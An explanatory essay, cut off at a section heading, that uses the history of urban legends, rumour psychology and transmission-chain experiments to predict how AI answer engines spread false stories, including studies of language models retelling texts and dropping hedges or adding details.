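# What the history of urban legends and hoaxes predicts about AI answer engines

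## What are urban legends, hoaxes and AI answer engines?

An urban legend is a story told as true or possibly true, set in the recent past, with many versions and no traceable first witness. Folklorists have collected these stories for decades, and psychologists have studied why people pass on legends and the related forms of rumours and hoaxes. An answer engine is an AI product that answers questions in written text instead of a list of links. Examples include chatbots with web search and the AI Overviews above Google's search results. False stories that used to spread by conversation, newspaper and email now reach people through these products too. The history of such stories may help predict which ones answer engines will spread, provided they spread in similar enough ways.

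### Legend, rumour and hoax

People mix up words such as "rumour" and "legend" in everyday speech, and scholars are not much stricter. In *Rumor, Gossip and Urban Legends*, DiFonzo and Bordia (2007) mention a conference of specialists who could not agree on what separates the two. They propose looking beyond a statement's content to the situation that gives rise to it and what people are doing when they pass it on.

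A rumour is an unverified claim that people pass on while they try to make sense of an unclear situation. In the week after the atomic bomb destroyed Hiroshima, people traded explanations of what had happened. Some said the Allies had used a fine mist of gasoline. Others said, correctly, that the energy came from splitting small particles. A rumour can therefore be true, but it counts as a rumour because the evidence for it is weak at the time.

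A legend is longer than a rumour and has a plot. In "The Boyfriend's Death", a teenage couple on the way to a party hear on the news that a killer is loose, and then their car stalls. The boyfriend goes for help and tells the girl to stay under a blanket until she hears three knocks. The knocking continues past three, because his body is hanging from a branch and bumping against the car. Unlike rumours, which belong to one place and time, legends spread to new settings, and tellers change the details to fit. DiFonzo and Bordia cite the story of a captive soldier who hides a message behind a postage stamp, which reappeared in several wars.

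A hoax is a deliberate falsehood presented as fact, whether as a joke, a test or a deception. For April Fools' Day 2020, the journalist Ben Black wrote on his community news site that Guinness World Records had recognised the Welsh town of Cwmbran for having the most roundabouts per square kilometre. He made up the figure and a quote from a resident, and marked the story as a prank the same afternoon. The BBC article *'Google AI presented my April Fools' story as real news'* reports what happened to the story afterwards.

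The clearest differences are in origin and intent. A hoax has an author who knows that it is false. A rumour starts as somebody's attempt at an explanation, and most of the people repeating it would like to know whether it is right. A legend has no author that anyone can find, and people tell it because they believe it, or half believe it and like the story. The Museum of Hoaxes, in *What Is A Hoax?*, draws the line at authorship: the tale that the department store Neiman Marcus charged a woman $250 for a cookie recipe is a legend, but it would turn into a hoax the moment an author came to light. (The museum also requires that the public has seen through the deception. That condition is unhelpful when the falsehoods of interest include some that nobody has exposed yet.)

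People who repeat a story may not share the first teller's intent, though. Someone who copied Black's joke article without noticing the date, for example, was passing it on as fact.

### How an answer engine produces a reply

Every answer engine is built around a language model, a program that predicts the next word of a text from the words before it. A company trains the model by running it on a very large body of text and adjusting the numbers inside it, called weights, until it predicts well. The company then fixes the weights and releases the model. Anything the model can state without looking it up comes from those weights.

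A model's training text ends at a date called the knowledge cutoff. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives 30 April 2026 for the model it documents. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives June 2026 for a model released on 1 September, and February 2025 for the cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5, which was still on offer. Without web search, Haiku's answers that September were about a year and a half out of date. The February date is Haiku's "reliable" cutoff, the point up to which its knowledge is most extensive. Its training text runs to July 2025, according to Anthropic's help page *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*. The two dates probably differ because people keep writing about an event for months, so the training text contains little about events shortly before it ends. This could matter a good deal for hoaxes, because the false story comes out before the debunking.

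The second step, retrieval, is optional. When a user asks a question, the system fetches web pages and gives them to the model. Google explains in its guide for website owners that, in its own products, the model turns the question into several related searches, and the ordinary search index supplies current pages for them. A question about a lawn full of weeds might lead to searches for herbicides, chemical-free weed removal and weed prevention. In the last step, the model writes a single text with links, drawing on the pages and its weights.

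Answer engines vary widely in how much they rely on the model's training and how much on retrieved web pages. In *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI*, Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues (2025) put 4,706 queries to Google's ordinary search and to five answer engines. Perplexity's Sonar consulted an average of 14 pages per query and AI Overviews 9. A version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that searched only when the question seemed to require it averaged less than one. It correctly named the capitals of 249 countries and territories without searching, while AI Overviews, which did retrieve pages, gave Atlanta as the capital of the country Georgia. But when asked for the cause of death of the boxer Ricky Hatton, who had just died, the GPT-4o version reported that he was alive. These tests date from September 2025, but the arrangement is still in use. OpenAI lists web search as a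 separate tool that GPT-6 Astra can call.

### One claim in two places

A false claim can therefore be in the model's weights, on web pages that retrieval may fetch, or in both. A page's owner can correct the page in a minute, and an answer engine can use the new version once the search index has picked it up. But the weights stay the same until the company changes or replaces the model, and people who still use the old model keep the old weights.

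When the stores disagree, something has to settle the answer. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes the outcome as a weighted choice. In simplified notation, each possible answer $a$ gets a total, and the model gives the answer with the highest one:

$$\text{total}(a) = w \cdot M(a) + (1 - w) \cdot P(a)$$

Here $M(a)$ is how strongly the model favours the answer with no pages in front of it, and $P(a)$ is how strongly it favours the answer with the retrieved pages there. The number $w$, between 0 and 1, is the pull of memory, and it differs from question to question. Take some invented scores. From memory alone, "the legend is true" gets 4 and "the legend is false" gets 1; with the pages, they get 1 and 3. If $w$ is 0.2, the totals are 1.6 and 2.6, and the answer is "false". If $w$ is 0.8, they are 3.4 and 1.4, and the same pages fail to stop the model from confirming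 the legend. (The formula is an abstraction. Nobody can open a model and find $w$ written down.)

In practice, $w$ is high for well-known facts and low where the model is unsure. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) measures this for cases where the model already has its own answer when it receives a text that contradicts it. Across the models tested, the odds of following the text fell by 31 to 40% with each step up a logarithmic scale of the fact's popularity. Llama, Meta's open model, followed the text in about 85% of answers for the facts it held least firmly, and still did so in 54% for the facts it held most firmly.

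If answer engines handle claims about legends as they handle other facts, an engine relies heavily on its model's weights for a famous legend, but almost entirely on the pages it retrieves for an obscure topic such as Cwmbran's roundabouts. That makes data voids, which are obscure topics with few reliable pages, a weak spot.

The model's weights and the pages it retrieves also affect each other. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of conflict: a page may contradict the model's memory, retrieved pages may contradict one another, and the weights may be inconsistent, so that the same question in different words gets a different answer. When pages conflict, models tend to favor the one that matches their memory, according to *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*. A falsehood in the weights can therefore lead a model to choose a bad page over a good one.

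### Amplifying and dampening

A false claim is unchallenged when it appears with no denial or sign of doubt. An answer engine amplifies the claim if more people encounter it unchallenged than would have through a search engine or another person, and dampens it if fewer do.

An answer engine's error rate alone does not determine whether it amplifies or dampens a legend, because the definition compares the engine with an ordinary results page. Suppose 100 people wonder about a legend, and the engine wrongly confirms it to 5 of them. If a results page would have shown 20 of them only support for the legend, the engine dampens it. If the results page would have done so for only 2, the engine amplifies it.

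Some general evidence comes from Kirsten and colleagues, who compared search results with answer engines' replies to questions that allow only yes, no or a mixed answer. They labelled each of the top ten search results separately, and all ten agreed for just 16% of the questions. The answer engines gave a flat yes in 55% of their replies, a flat no in 19% and a mixed answer in 26%. Ten labels will disagree more often than one, so the contrast is partly built into the method, and a reply that sides with the better evidence may serve a reader well. Still, readers of a generated answer often won't see a dispute that a results page would usually show them. The answer may omit the sources disputing a legend when its verdict is wrong, and those supporting the legend when its verdict is right.

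An engine's answer to the same question can also change within minutes. When asked whether the Spanish province of Soria borders Navarre, AI Overviews answered no, then yes five minutes later. Depending on the engine, between 9% and 27% of replies switched between yes and no over five minutes, even with the randomness setting at zero wherever the product allowed it. One screenshot of an engine repeating a hoax is therefore weak evidence of what most people who ask will read.

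*How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, 2026) compared the sources behind Google's ordinary results, AI Overviews and the chatbot Gemini for the same queries. The three used largely different sources, with an average overlap below 0.2 on the Jaccard index (the number of sources two lists share, divided by the number of distinct sources across both). Ordinary search was significantly more likely to return popular, government and educational sites. This gives some reason to expect the newer products to amplify legends more, though a popular site can carry a legend as well as any other.

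### Five stages in the life of a false story

The roundabout story is small and harmless, but it passed through every stage where we can compare old and new ways of spreading a falsehood.

It began as one man's joke. Answer engines add another source of falsehoods, because a model can produce one that no person wrote. Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, argues that such errors need their own category. They fit poorly into the older ones, because nobody meant to deceive or was trying to make sense of an unclear situation.

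Next, the story is retold, and the retelling can leave out that it was a joke. A larger national news site picked up Black's story without his permission the day after he published it. In a similar case that Shao recounts, AI Overviews cited an April Fools' piece about "microscopic bees powering computers" as fact in February 2025.

Sourcing is the stage at which a claim begins to appear supported. By 2025 a website for learner drivers was also repeating the Cwmbran record, and its article appeared beneath Google's AI summary of the same claim. Anyone checking would have found several pages that agreed, but all of them traced back to one invented number. This pattern is known as circular sourcing.

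Survival is how long a claim lasts after people stop talking about it. Black had forgotten about the story until he searched for his old ones five years later and found Google's AI presenting it as real information. The news site's copy was still online, though he had tried to have it removed.

In this case, the correction came within hours. It changed Black's own page but not the copies. If the claim had also entered a model's weights, it could not have been corrected there by editing a page.

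### Why the comparison might fail

The main reason for doubt is that people pass stories on for social reasons, and models have none. DiFonzo and Bordia define rumours and legends by their tellers' motives. People repeat a warning about a computer virus because it offers some control over a threat. They speak badly of a rival group to feel better about their own. One caller to a radio programme confessed that he had spread a false story that his boss had herpes because he was angry with him. The story lasted at least two years. Legends give their tellers entertainment and a moral. All these tellers choose what to pass on, and a story that serves no one's purposes soon stops spreading.

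An answer engine doesn't choose which stories to pass on. It replies when someone asks, whether the claim is dull or gruesome, and Shao describes its errors as arising "without explicit belief systems, epistemic intent, or communicative goals". A prediction such as "this story will spread because people enjoy telling it" has no obvious counterpart in a model.

The objection is serious, especially for retelling, where the human record depends most on the teller's motives. It is weaker for sourcing and correction, which depend more on who copied from whom and on whether anyone went back to fix the copies. People also wrote most of the text that models learn from, so the weights already reflect what people liked to repeat. And people still choose the questions and pass on the answers.

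## What happens to a false story as people retell it?

Psychologists study retelling with transmission chains, experiments in which each participant retells the version they received from the previous participant. These experiments mostly show how memory changes a story. Outside the laboratory, people also choose which stories to tell and to whom, and folklorists have paid more attention to those choices.

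### The first chains

In *Remembering* (1932, reissued 1995), the Cambridge psychologist Frederic Bartlett describes giving one person a text to read twice. That person wrote it out from memory 15 to 30 minutes later, and the next person read the written version. Bartlett later said that a friend had suggested the method by mentioning Russian Scandal, a party game in which players whisper a message down a line. His best-known text was "The War of the Ghosts", a Native American story of about 330 words. Two young men meet warriors in a canoe, and one goes to fight alongside them. He realises that they are ghosts, feels no pain when the others say he has been shot, and dies the next morning.

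After ten retellings in one of Bartlett's chains, the story was less than half as long and the ghosts had gone. In the original, one of the men refuses to go because his relatives do not know where he is. By the end of the chain, he had an old mother at home who depended on him. Bartlett argued that people rebuild a story from a few remembered details and their expectations, which he called a schema, of how such things usually go. Details that fit the schema tend to survive, while others disappear or turn into something more familiar.

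Ost and Costall explain in *Misremembering Bartlett* that Bartlett chose such a foreign story to learn how material changes when it passes from one culture to another. But people distorted familiar material nearly as much. When he sent a newspaper report of a cricket match down a chain of young men who followed the sport, they made nearly every possible error.

Much of the damage seems to come from the change of teller. The experiment in *Bartlett revisited* compared one person recalling a list of words several times with several people passing the list along. Recall of the original words held steady in the first case and fell markedly in the second. (Word lists have no plot to hold them together, so stories may lose less.)

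In the 1940s, the American psychologists Gordon Allport and Leo Postman studied how a description changes as people pass it on by word of mouth, and they published the full account in 1947. One person described a picture on a screen, in about twenty details, to someone who could not see it. That person repeated the description to the next, and so on through six or seven people, all of whom were told to be accurate. About 70% of the details disappeared within five or six retellings.

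Allport and Postman named three ways a story changes as people retell it. In levelling, people drop details. In sharpening, they give more weight to the few details they keep. In assimilation, they alter details to suit what they expect, fear or dislike. One of the pictures used in the study showed a white man holding a razor in a scene with a Black man. After several retellings, people described the Black man as holding it. Macmillan's *Spreading Rumors* presents this change as a drift towards racial stereotypes. Later writers have often distorted the study itself by presenting it as an example of unreliable eyewitnesses, although the people passing on the description had never seen the picture.

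A wartime rumour from New England went through all three changes. Allport and Postman report it in a 1945 paper, reprinted in Schramm's *The Process and Effects of Mass Communication* (1960). A coal ship sank by accident near the Cape Cod Canal, but the rumour said that a torpedo had sunk an American ship with thousands of nurses aboard. Levelling removed the coal and the accident. Sharpening made the sinking the centre of a much bigger disaster. Assimilation added the torpedo, since people in 1942 expected enemy attacks, and probably the nurses too, whose deaths made the attack more shocking. Nobody wrote down the versions in between, so we can't tell which change came first or how many tellers it took.

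### Why importance times ambiguity?

Allport and Postman also proposed a rule for how much rumour a subject will produce, which they called the basic law of rumour:

$$R \sim i \times a$$

$R$ is the amount of rumour circulating, $i$ is the importance of the subject to the people concerned, and $a$ is the ambiguity of the evidence about it. The sign $\sim$ means "varies with", so the rule doesn't give exact numbers.

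They multiplied importance by ambiguity because they thought that neither could produce a rumour alone. Their example was the price of camels in Afghanistan, which most Americans neither know nor care about. Suppose it scores 9 out of 10 for ambiguity and 0 for importance. Adding the scores gives 9, which wrongly predicts many rumours about camel prices. Multiplying them gives 0. The formula also implies that clear information reduces rumour most on subjects that people care about. If an announcement halves the ambiguity from 8 to 4, the product falls from 72 to 36 for a subject with an importance of 9, but only from 16 to 8 for one with an importance of 2.

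The Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941 was both important and ambiguous, and rumours spread that the American fleet was "wiped out" and that Washington was hiding the losses. President Roosevelt devoted a broadcast to denying the rumours on 23 February 1942. Three days earlier, Allport and Postman had happened to ask about 200 college students whether the losses were greater than the official report stated, and 68% thought so. They put the question to a similar group two days after the speech. About two thirds of those who had missed it still believed the rumours. Among those who had heard or read it, roughly 44% still did, even though the denial came from the president. The students who followed the speech may have trusted the government more to begin with, so the speech may have changed fewer minds than the 24-point drop suggests.

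Few studies have tested the formula directly. Allport and Postman adapted it from earlier work on how people make predictions, and later researchers found importance hard to measure. The best early evidence is Schachter and Burdick's *A field experiment on rumor transmission and distortion* (1955). They planted a rumour among people who were already puzzled about what was going on, and it spread far more when the issue was important. This supports the role of importance in the formula, but because ambiguity was high throughout, the comparison couldn't test whether importance and ambiguity multiply. That would take at least four groups, combining high and low importance with high and low ambiguity, to see whether importance matters more when the evidence is unclear.

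The psychologist Ralph Rosnow later objected that the formula leaves out emotion, and revised the theory to include anxiety and how readily people believe the rumour. *How idle is idle talk?*, a review of a century of rumour research, also points out that people who exchange rumours often create the ambiguity themselves. Someone who asks "but why are they *really* renovating the offices?" can make a dull event seem mysterious. In that case ambiguity is partly a result of the rumour, and a correlation between the two is weak evidence of which caused the other. The formula is still used, including in the framework for assessing rumours in Issues in Science and Technology's *Rumors Have Rules*. It is probably best treated as a claim that both conditions matter, rather than as an exact equation.

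### What folklorists found outside the laboratory

Jan Harold Brunvand, the American folklorist who popularized the term "urban legend", noticed that tellers usually credit the story to a "friend of a friend", a source close enough to sound trustworthy but too distant for anyone to question. He also found that tellers add local details while the plot stays much the same. In "The Vanishing Hitchhiker", a driver gives a girl a lift home, finds the back seat empty on arrival, and learns from her father that she died in a crash at the spot where he picked her up. Brunvand traced the story back to the 1870s. One version is set at a crossroads outside Baltimore and gives the father's address as 13 North Charles Street.

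Guerini and Strapparava (2016), in *Why Do Urban Legends Go Viral?*, checked the importance of such details by computer. They compared 2,518 legends from the fact-checking website Snopes with 1,860 fairy-tale texts and 3,575 news articles on similar subjects. The legends contained about four names of people, places, organisations and the like per hundred words, compared with fewer than two in the fairy tales and about six in the news. Dates and times were also more common in the legends than in the fairy tales, but less common than in the news. The wording of the legends was slightly less emotional than that of the news, but the events they described were about as emotional as those in the fairy tales.

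In one email from the collection, a business traveller accepts a drink from a stranger in a bar and wakes up in a bath of ice with both kidneys missing. The email describes this flatly, names New Orleans, calls the story "documented and confirmable" and is signed "Jerry Mayfield". A reader has no practical way to check these details.

Guerini and Strapparava took their legends from Snopes, which collects stories that are already popular, so their comparison includes none that failed to spread. Despite the paper's title, they also did not measure how far any legend spread. The comparison supports Brunvand's description of legends, but it can't show that names and places make legends spread.

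The folklorists Linda Dégh and Andrew Vázsonyi described legend-telling as a debate about belief, and objected to the idea that legends pass from believers to new believers. One person tells the story, another says it happened to someone they know, a third calls it nonsense, and a fourth defends part of it. The sceptics help keep the legend going because they repeat it when they argue about it.

They also argued that stories travel through particular channels, which they called conduits. People who enjoy ghost stories tell them to others who enjoy them, and who therefore remember and retell them well. A listener who doesn't enjoy a ghost story may forget it or turn it into a joke. A laboratory chain doesn't reproduce this pattern, because the experimenter chooses the next listener.

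Walter Anderson, a folklorist who worked in Estonia and Germany, asked in the 1920s why folktales change so little over centuries even though each retelling introduces mistakes. His answer, the law of self-correction, was that people usually hear a story several times, often from several tellers, and settle on the version that most of them share.

Some simple arithmetic shows how strong the effect could be. Suppose each teller has a 20% chance of getting a particular detail wrong. In a single-file chain, the chance that the detail survives five tellers is $0.8^5$, or about 33%. Now suppose that a listener hears three tellers who know the right version and make their mistakes independently, and goes with the majority. At least two of the three must be wrong for the listener to go astray, which happens about 10% of the time:

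$$3 \times 0.2^2 \times 0.8 + 0.2^3 = 0.104$$

A listener who hears the story from three people has about half the risk of error of someone who hears it from one, and every later listener who hears it from several people has a similarly lower risk. But the calculation fails if all three tellers learned the story from one person who had already garbled it. Self-correction also preserves whichever version is common, even if that version is false.

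### Which stories do people pass on?

Most legends never become famous, and what people choose to retell may explain more of this than what they remember. *Emotional Selection in Memes* (Heath, Bell and Sternberg, 2001) tested whether emotion affects that choice, using disgust because its appeal is less obvious than that of humour or fear. When 63 students rated 112 legends, they were more willing to pass on the ones they found disgusting, interesting, surprising or plausible. Whether a legend contained a moral or practical advice made no difference.

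Disgusting legends might simply be better stories, so the second experiment varied the level of disgust within the same story. In one legend, a man finds a dead rat in his soft drink. He notices the smell and doesn't drink in the mild version, drinks the liquid in the middle version, and also swallows pieces of the rat in the strong version. Forty-two students each read 12 legends at one of these levels. On a seven-point scale, the students were 0.71 points more willing to pass on the strong versions than the mild ones, although they found the strong versions less plausible. They were no more willing to pass on the middle versions than the mild ones. For half of the stories, the strong version was the one already in circulation, and the researchers had trouble inventing a more disgusting one.

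Students may not actually repeat the stories they say they would, so for the third study Heath and colleagues counted how many of ten urban-legend websites listed each of 76 disgusting legends. They scored every legend for seven triggers of disgust, such as eating something contaminated or touching bodily fluids. Each additional trigger raised the chance of appearing on one more site by about 20%. All 76 legends had at least one trigger, so the study could not test whether disgusting legends appear on more sites than funny or frightening ones.

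Anger may work in a similar way. During the Detroit race riot of 1943, a rumour spread among white residents that a white woman had been raped on a bridge. Later versions added that the attacker had killed her, and then that he had thrown her baby into the river. Black residents had a nearly identical rumour in which white sailors threw a Black baby from the bridge. Heath and colleagues cite these as stories that changed in ways that would make listeners angrier, but the evidence comes from observers' accounts, not a controlled experiment.

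In *Serial killers, spiders and cybersex*, Stubbersfield, Tehrani and Flynn (2015) studied which legends people remember and which they would choose. They ran 20 chains of three people and gave every chain four texts of about 90 words each: a legend about social relationships, one about a threat to survival, one that combined the two, and a description of how Cheddar Gorge formed, adapted from Wikipedia. Participants typed what they remembered and did not know that anyone else would read it.

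People remembered the social and combined legends best, then the survival legends, then the gorge text. Adding danger to a social story did not make people remember it better. In one chain of retellings, someone accidentally turned the boss in a story about a secretary into a woman, and the next retelling made the boss a man again. This looks like assimilation, though it is only one case.

When another 30 students ranked the same six legends by how much they wanted to read them or pass them on, neither social nor survival legends had a reliable advantage. People seem to favour social content when they remember legends rather than when they choose what to read or pass on, though this evidence comes from a small group reporting what they would do. Disgust has a wider effect. Stubbersfield and colleagues cite Kimmo Eriksson and Julie Coultas (2014), who found that disgusting content helped legends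 at all three stages, when people chose what to read, recalled the stories and chose what to pass on.

In a later chain experiment, Stubbersfield found that the 120 participants recalled highly emotional legends more accurately than unemotional ones, whether the emotion was pleasant or unpleasant. Amusement and surprise can therefore help a story survive, just as disgust can.

### Do laboratory chains exaggerate the changes?

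In most of these chains, each person gets the story once, from one source, and cannot ask about it. In ordinary life, a listener can ask who told it or hear it again from somebody else. Anderson's law suggests that the laboratory removes what keeps stories stable.

Bartlett admitted that writing out a story one has read is very different from telling it to listeners, and he wrote elsewhere that stories within a group are often "remarkably persistent". He also thought that people take more care in experiments than usual, which would make everyday changes larger than those in the laboratory. Allport and Postman conceded that real listeners can cross-examine a teller, but said that listeners seldom do.

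The field test gives the objection more weight. Schachter and Burdick found no distortion in the rumour they had planted, and noted the contrast with chain experiments. People could discuss it freely and hear it repeatedly, as Anderson would want. But this was only one rumour, and it was short, so it had few details to lose. The collier and the Detroit rumours show that large changes happen outside the laboratory too, at least when people are frightened or angry.

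Careful retelling helps only a little. When students wrote down a story as if for the police, they kept about 25% of its details on average over a chain of five, compared with 20% when they wrote as if for a friend. The difference had disappeared by the fourth retelling. A careful teller cannot restore details that earlier tellers left out unless they have another source to consult.

So the chains are better evidence for which parts of a story are likely to be lost or changed than for how distorted it will become in a real community. An answer engine that retrieves several independent pages is somewhat like Anderson's listener, who hears a story from several tellers. One that works from a single page is closer to Bartlett's participants, except that it still has the text while it writes.

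### Three predictions

**Qualifiers disappear before vivid details.** A qualifier limits a claim, as "apparently" and "according to one report" do. A vivid detail is one the listener can picture, such as a knife or a named street. One of the legends used by Stubbersfield and colleagues ended: "Apparently, the poor boy had been attacked as part of a gang initiation". In most of the ten chains of people who retold it, "apparently" was gone by the second retelling. "Attacked" became "stabbed" in two chains and "murdered" in another. "Apparently" probably disappeared because the plot works just as well without it. The evidence is only one word in one legend, but the pattern is easy to test on other texts, including in chains of language models. The prediction fails if models keep qualifiers like "apparently" as reliably as they keep vivid details.

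**Emotionally charged versions spread more.** There is good evidence for this in people, because emotion affects both what they remember and what they choose to tell. It is less clear why an answer engine would favor these versions, since it doesn't have to remember a page it has just retrieved. If it does favor them, the most likely cause is that they have more copies in the training text and on the web. A fair test would give a model a mild and an emotionally charged version of the same legend, equally well sourced, and check which one it repeats.

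**Falsehoods spread best where reliable information is scarce.** The sociologist Tamotsu Shibutani argued in 1966 that rumours grow out of "an unsatisfied demand for news" and stop when the demand falls or the supply catches up. For answer engines, the nearest equivalent of short supply is the data void, but the match is inexact because too many conflicting reports can also leave people uncertain. *Rumors on the Agenda* (Fine, Nord and colleagues, 2025) describes a public with more claims than it can judge and no guide it trusts. A topic with a thousand bad pages and two good ones may therefore be as risky as one with no pages.

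The importance of a subject mainly affects how many people ask an answer engine about it. The number who receive a false answer is the number who ask multiplied by the chance that the answer is false, a product much like the one in Allport and Postman's formula. But important subjects also attract reliable reporting, usually after a delay. False answers should therefore reach the most people in the first hours or days of a major event, when many people are asking and little reliable information exists.

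## What happens to a story when language models retell it?

Researchers also run transmission chains with a language model in place of people. Each retelling comes from a new session that receives only an instruction and the previous version. Three retellings per chain are standard with people, according to *From Storytelling to Facebook*, but researchers can run 50 or 100 with models. A model still has the text while it writes, so forgetting can't explain why a detail disappears.

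### Which details does a model keep?

Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023), in *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, had ChatGPT-3 retell stories from earlier studies of people. Each of their five experiments tested for a bias already found in chains of people retelling stories, and the model showed all five. Its retellings favoured details that fitted gender stereotypes, negative details, social information, threats, and ideas that break the rules of biology. Acerbi and Stubbersfield suggest that such content is widespread in the training data, and that models could magnify people's preference for it. The second suggestion needs more evidence, because a model that only has the same bias as people would pass it on without making it stronger.

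They also counted only what was left of the original. *Humans create more novelty than ChatGPT when asked to retell a story* describes an experiment that counted additions as well, with 1,068 people rating the emotion in human and ChatGPT retellings. Overall emotion stayed stable, possibly because people and ChatGPT both keep negative details but add enough new material to balance them. If so, counting only the surviving details is a poor way to judge how the finished story reads.

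### Attractors

An attractor is a state that retellings drift towards from many different starting points. The term comes from research on how human culture changes. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, turned it into something measurable. They scored texts for a property such as length at the start and end of many chains, then fitted a straight line:

$$\text{end} = I + s \times \text{start}$$

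The slope $s$ measures how much the starting text still affects the final one. If $s$ is between $-1$ and 1, repeating the whole process leads to a fixed value, $I/(1-s)$, where $I$ is the intercept. This value is the attractor's position, and the attractor's strength is $1-|s|$. Suppose texts of 100 words end at 90 words and texts of 300 words end at 130. Then $s$ is 0.2 and $I$ is 70, so the position is 87.5 words and the strength is 0.8.

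Perez and colleagues ran chains of 50 retellings with six models, 20 starting texts and three instructions: rephrase the text without changing its meaning, take inspiration from it, or continue it. Every combination had an attractor by their definition. That is a weak test, because it only requires differences between the starting texts to shrink on average, and the final texts can still be widely scattered. The attractors were weakest for rephrasing and strongest for continuing. Toxicity, meaning rude or abusive language, fell to near zero very quickly. GPT-3.5 tended to shorten texts, while GPT-4o-mini tended to lengthen them.

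The results of a single retelling often didn't predict the results of later ones. When taking inspiration from a text, Mistral-7B at first wrote less toxic versions than Llama3-8B, but after nine retellings Llama's versions were much less toxic than Mistral's.

### One news article, 100 retellings

Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, ran the most detailed of these experiments, using Google's Gemini 3 Flash. They wrote a 195-word news article about the city of Riverside's plan to spend $4.7 million renovating three libraries. The article contained 26 details that they could track, including names, dates, amounts, quotations and hedges such as "likely to increase". They ran 100 chains of 100 retellings each, and at every step they instructed the model to "share the important parts of this information with the next AI agent".

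On average, 8.8 of the 26 details survived. About two thirds disappeared within the first 20 retellings, and after that the text hardly changed, ending at around 50 words. A final instruction to share the information with a human reader restored none of the lost details.

Some kinds of detail lasted far longer than others. The name Riverside survived in every chain and "City Council" in half of them. Dates survived 35% of the time and the 6–3 council vote 30%. The half-life, or the number of retellings after which half were gone, was one for hedges and between one and three for quotations. But the sample had only one place name and two hedges, all from the same article, so the exact ranking could easily change with another text.

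Ghafouri and Ferrara call this "compression without substitution", meaning that the model deletes information without replacing it. Their own examples don't fit that description. In the original article, a councilman who voted against the plan mentions a 2019 parks project that went 40% over budget. In the final version they print, the library project itself faces "potential budget overruns of up to 40%". That version also omits the councilman, so his objection reads as a fact about the project. The start of construction changes from "in January" to January 2024, although the original never mentions 2024.

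A short post about changing jobs gained even more details. The writer says that they are moving to Seattle and that their last day at the old company is 15 March. In the final version, 15 March is the start date of the new job, and the writer is looking for housing in three named areas close to the light rail line. None of the housing details were in the post, and Brunvand's legend tellers also added local details.

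### Do retellings become more certain?

The loss of hedges led Ghafouri and Ferrara to suggest "certainty inflation", in which a tentative claim reaches the end of the chain as a plain assertion. But in their next experiment, texts converged on a similar level of assertiveness whether they started out hedged or confident. They wrote ten texts about artificial sweeteners and weight, ranging from very hedged to absurdly confident ("mathematical fact"), and sent each through 100 chains. The texts started between 2.4 and 7.2 for assertiveness on a scale from 0 to 10, and all ten ended close to 4.4.

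The range of scores shrank from 4.81 points to 0.60. On Perez's measure, that is an attractor strength of nearly 0.9. The most confident texts moved further than the most hedged ones, which Ghafouri and Ferrara interpret as a stronger penalty for overconfidence. A simpler explanation is that the confident texts started further from 4.4.

The two findings are compatible if certainty inflation applies only to claims that start below the attractor. The library experiment could not have shown claims above the attractor becoming less certain, because it counted whether particular hedges survived and did not score how certain the final text sounded. In the printed example, the model dropped "likely to increase" but added a "potential" of its own. The clearest inflation in that example comes from dropping the speaker, when "the councilman argues that the timeline is unrealistic" becomes "a high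 probability of schedule delays".

For false stories, this suggests that retelling will make a cautious rumour sound more certain and a boastful hoax sound less certain, though it will still be a hoax. One of the most confident sweetener texts called it "irrefutable" that sweeteners dictate weight loss. Its final version says that people use them to reduce calories and manage their weight. That claim is more modest, but the text gives the reader no reason to doubt it.

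Retelling also changed texts that presented a disagreement. Retellings of an article describing three views on data privacy kept an average of 0.91 of them, and often replaced what people believed with an impersonal list of "trade-offs". When models retold four arguments about a policy together, the two that people tend to find more persuasive kept 25% of their key terms, compared with 14% for the other two. When models retold each argument separately, the gap was much smaller for housing policy and disappeared for campus speakers. A correct but unpersuasive objection to a good story could be lost in the same way, although no chain of retellings tested a legend alongside its debunking.

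### What happens to emotion?

Ghafouri and Ferrara also wrote the job-change post at five levels of emotion. On a seven-point scale, the most excited version ("I'M SHAKING") fell from 6.75 to 3.65 in retelling. The next most excited fell from 5.05 to 1.50, ending below a version that began only mildly emotional.

Each post in another set expressed one of five emotions. After 100 retellings, a second model that acted as judge still recognised anxiety in 96% of the anxious posts, anger in 94% of the angry ones and joy in 89% of the joyful ones, but hope in only 32% of the hopeful ones and disgust in 4% of the disgusted ones. It labelled most of the disgusted posts as hopeful. That last result is doubtful, because the judge had to pick one of the five emotions and had no neutral option. On a separate scale of positive and negative feeling, the posts that began as disgusted ended almost exactly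 at neutral, so many of the "hopeful" ones may have been bland.

Anxiety changed most at the last step, when the instruction switched from telling another AI agent to telling a human reader. The share of anxious posts that still read as anxious fell from 96% to 27%. For anger, the share fell from 94% to 59%. Ghafouri and Ferrara suspect that training a model to be helpful leads it to put a hopeful slant on bad news when writing for people, but they did not test this. The drop matters for answer engines either way, because they nearly always write for people.

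### What did human readers gain and lose?

For each of the five kinds of text, Ghafouri and Ferrara recruited about 200 people and showed them either originals or versions that had been through the whole chain. Readers of the original library article answered 81% of factual questions correctly, and readers of the retold one answered 42%. The drop comes from missing information rather than poor memory. Readers of the retold article did well on the cost and the level of public support (78% and 88% correct), which were still in the text. Almost nobody knew the number of jobs or who had objected, because the text no longer included either. These readers noticed that something was missing and rated the article less sufficient for forming an opinion.

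They had no such warning with the sweetener texts. On a seven-point scale, the hedged text's credibility rose from 3.78 to 4.42 after the chain, and the confident text's rose from 3.42 to 4.31. People were also more willing to share both. Ordinary prose might gain less, because these originals may have been easy to improve. One was so hedged that it called sweeteners "vague alternatives to sugar," and the other was close to a parody of an advertisement.

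The model also added a source to the hedged text. The original mentions "scattered observations" that "might suggest" an effect on weight, while the retold version begins "Recent research suggests". The version that readers found more credible therefore cited research that the original never mentioned. The experiment can't show how much that phrase contributed, because the model changed the rest of the text as well.

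Readers noticed other losses. Their ratings of how fairly the text on campus speakers presented both sides fell from 6.46 to 4.46 out of 7, and the retold job posts seemed much less genuine to them than the originals.

### Is it the model or the instruction?

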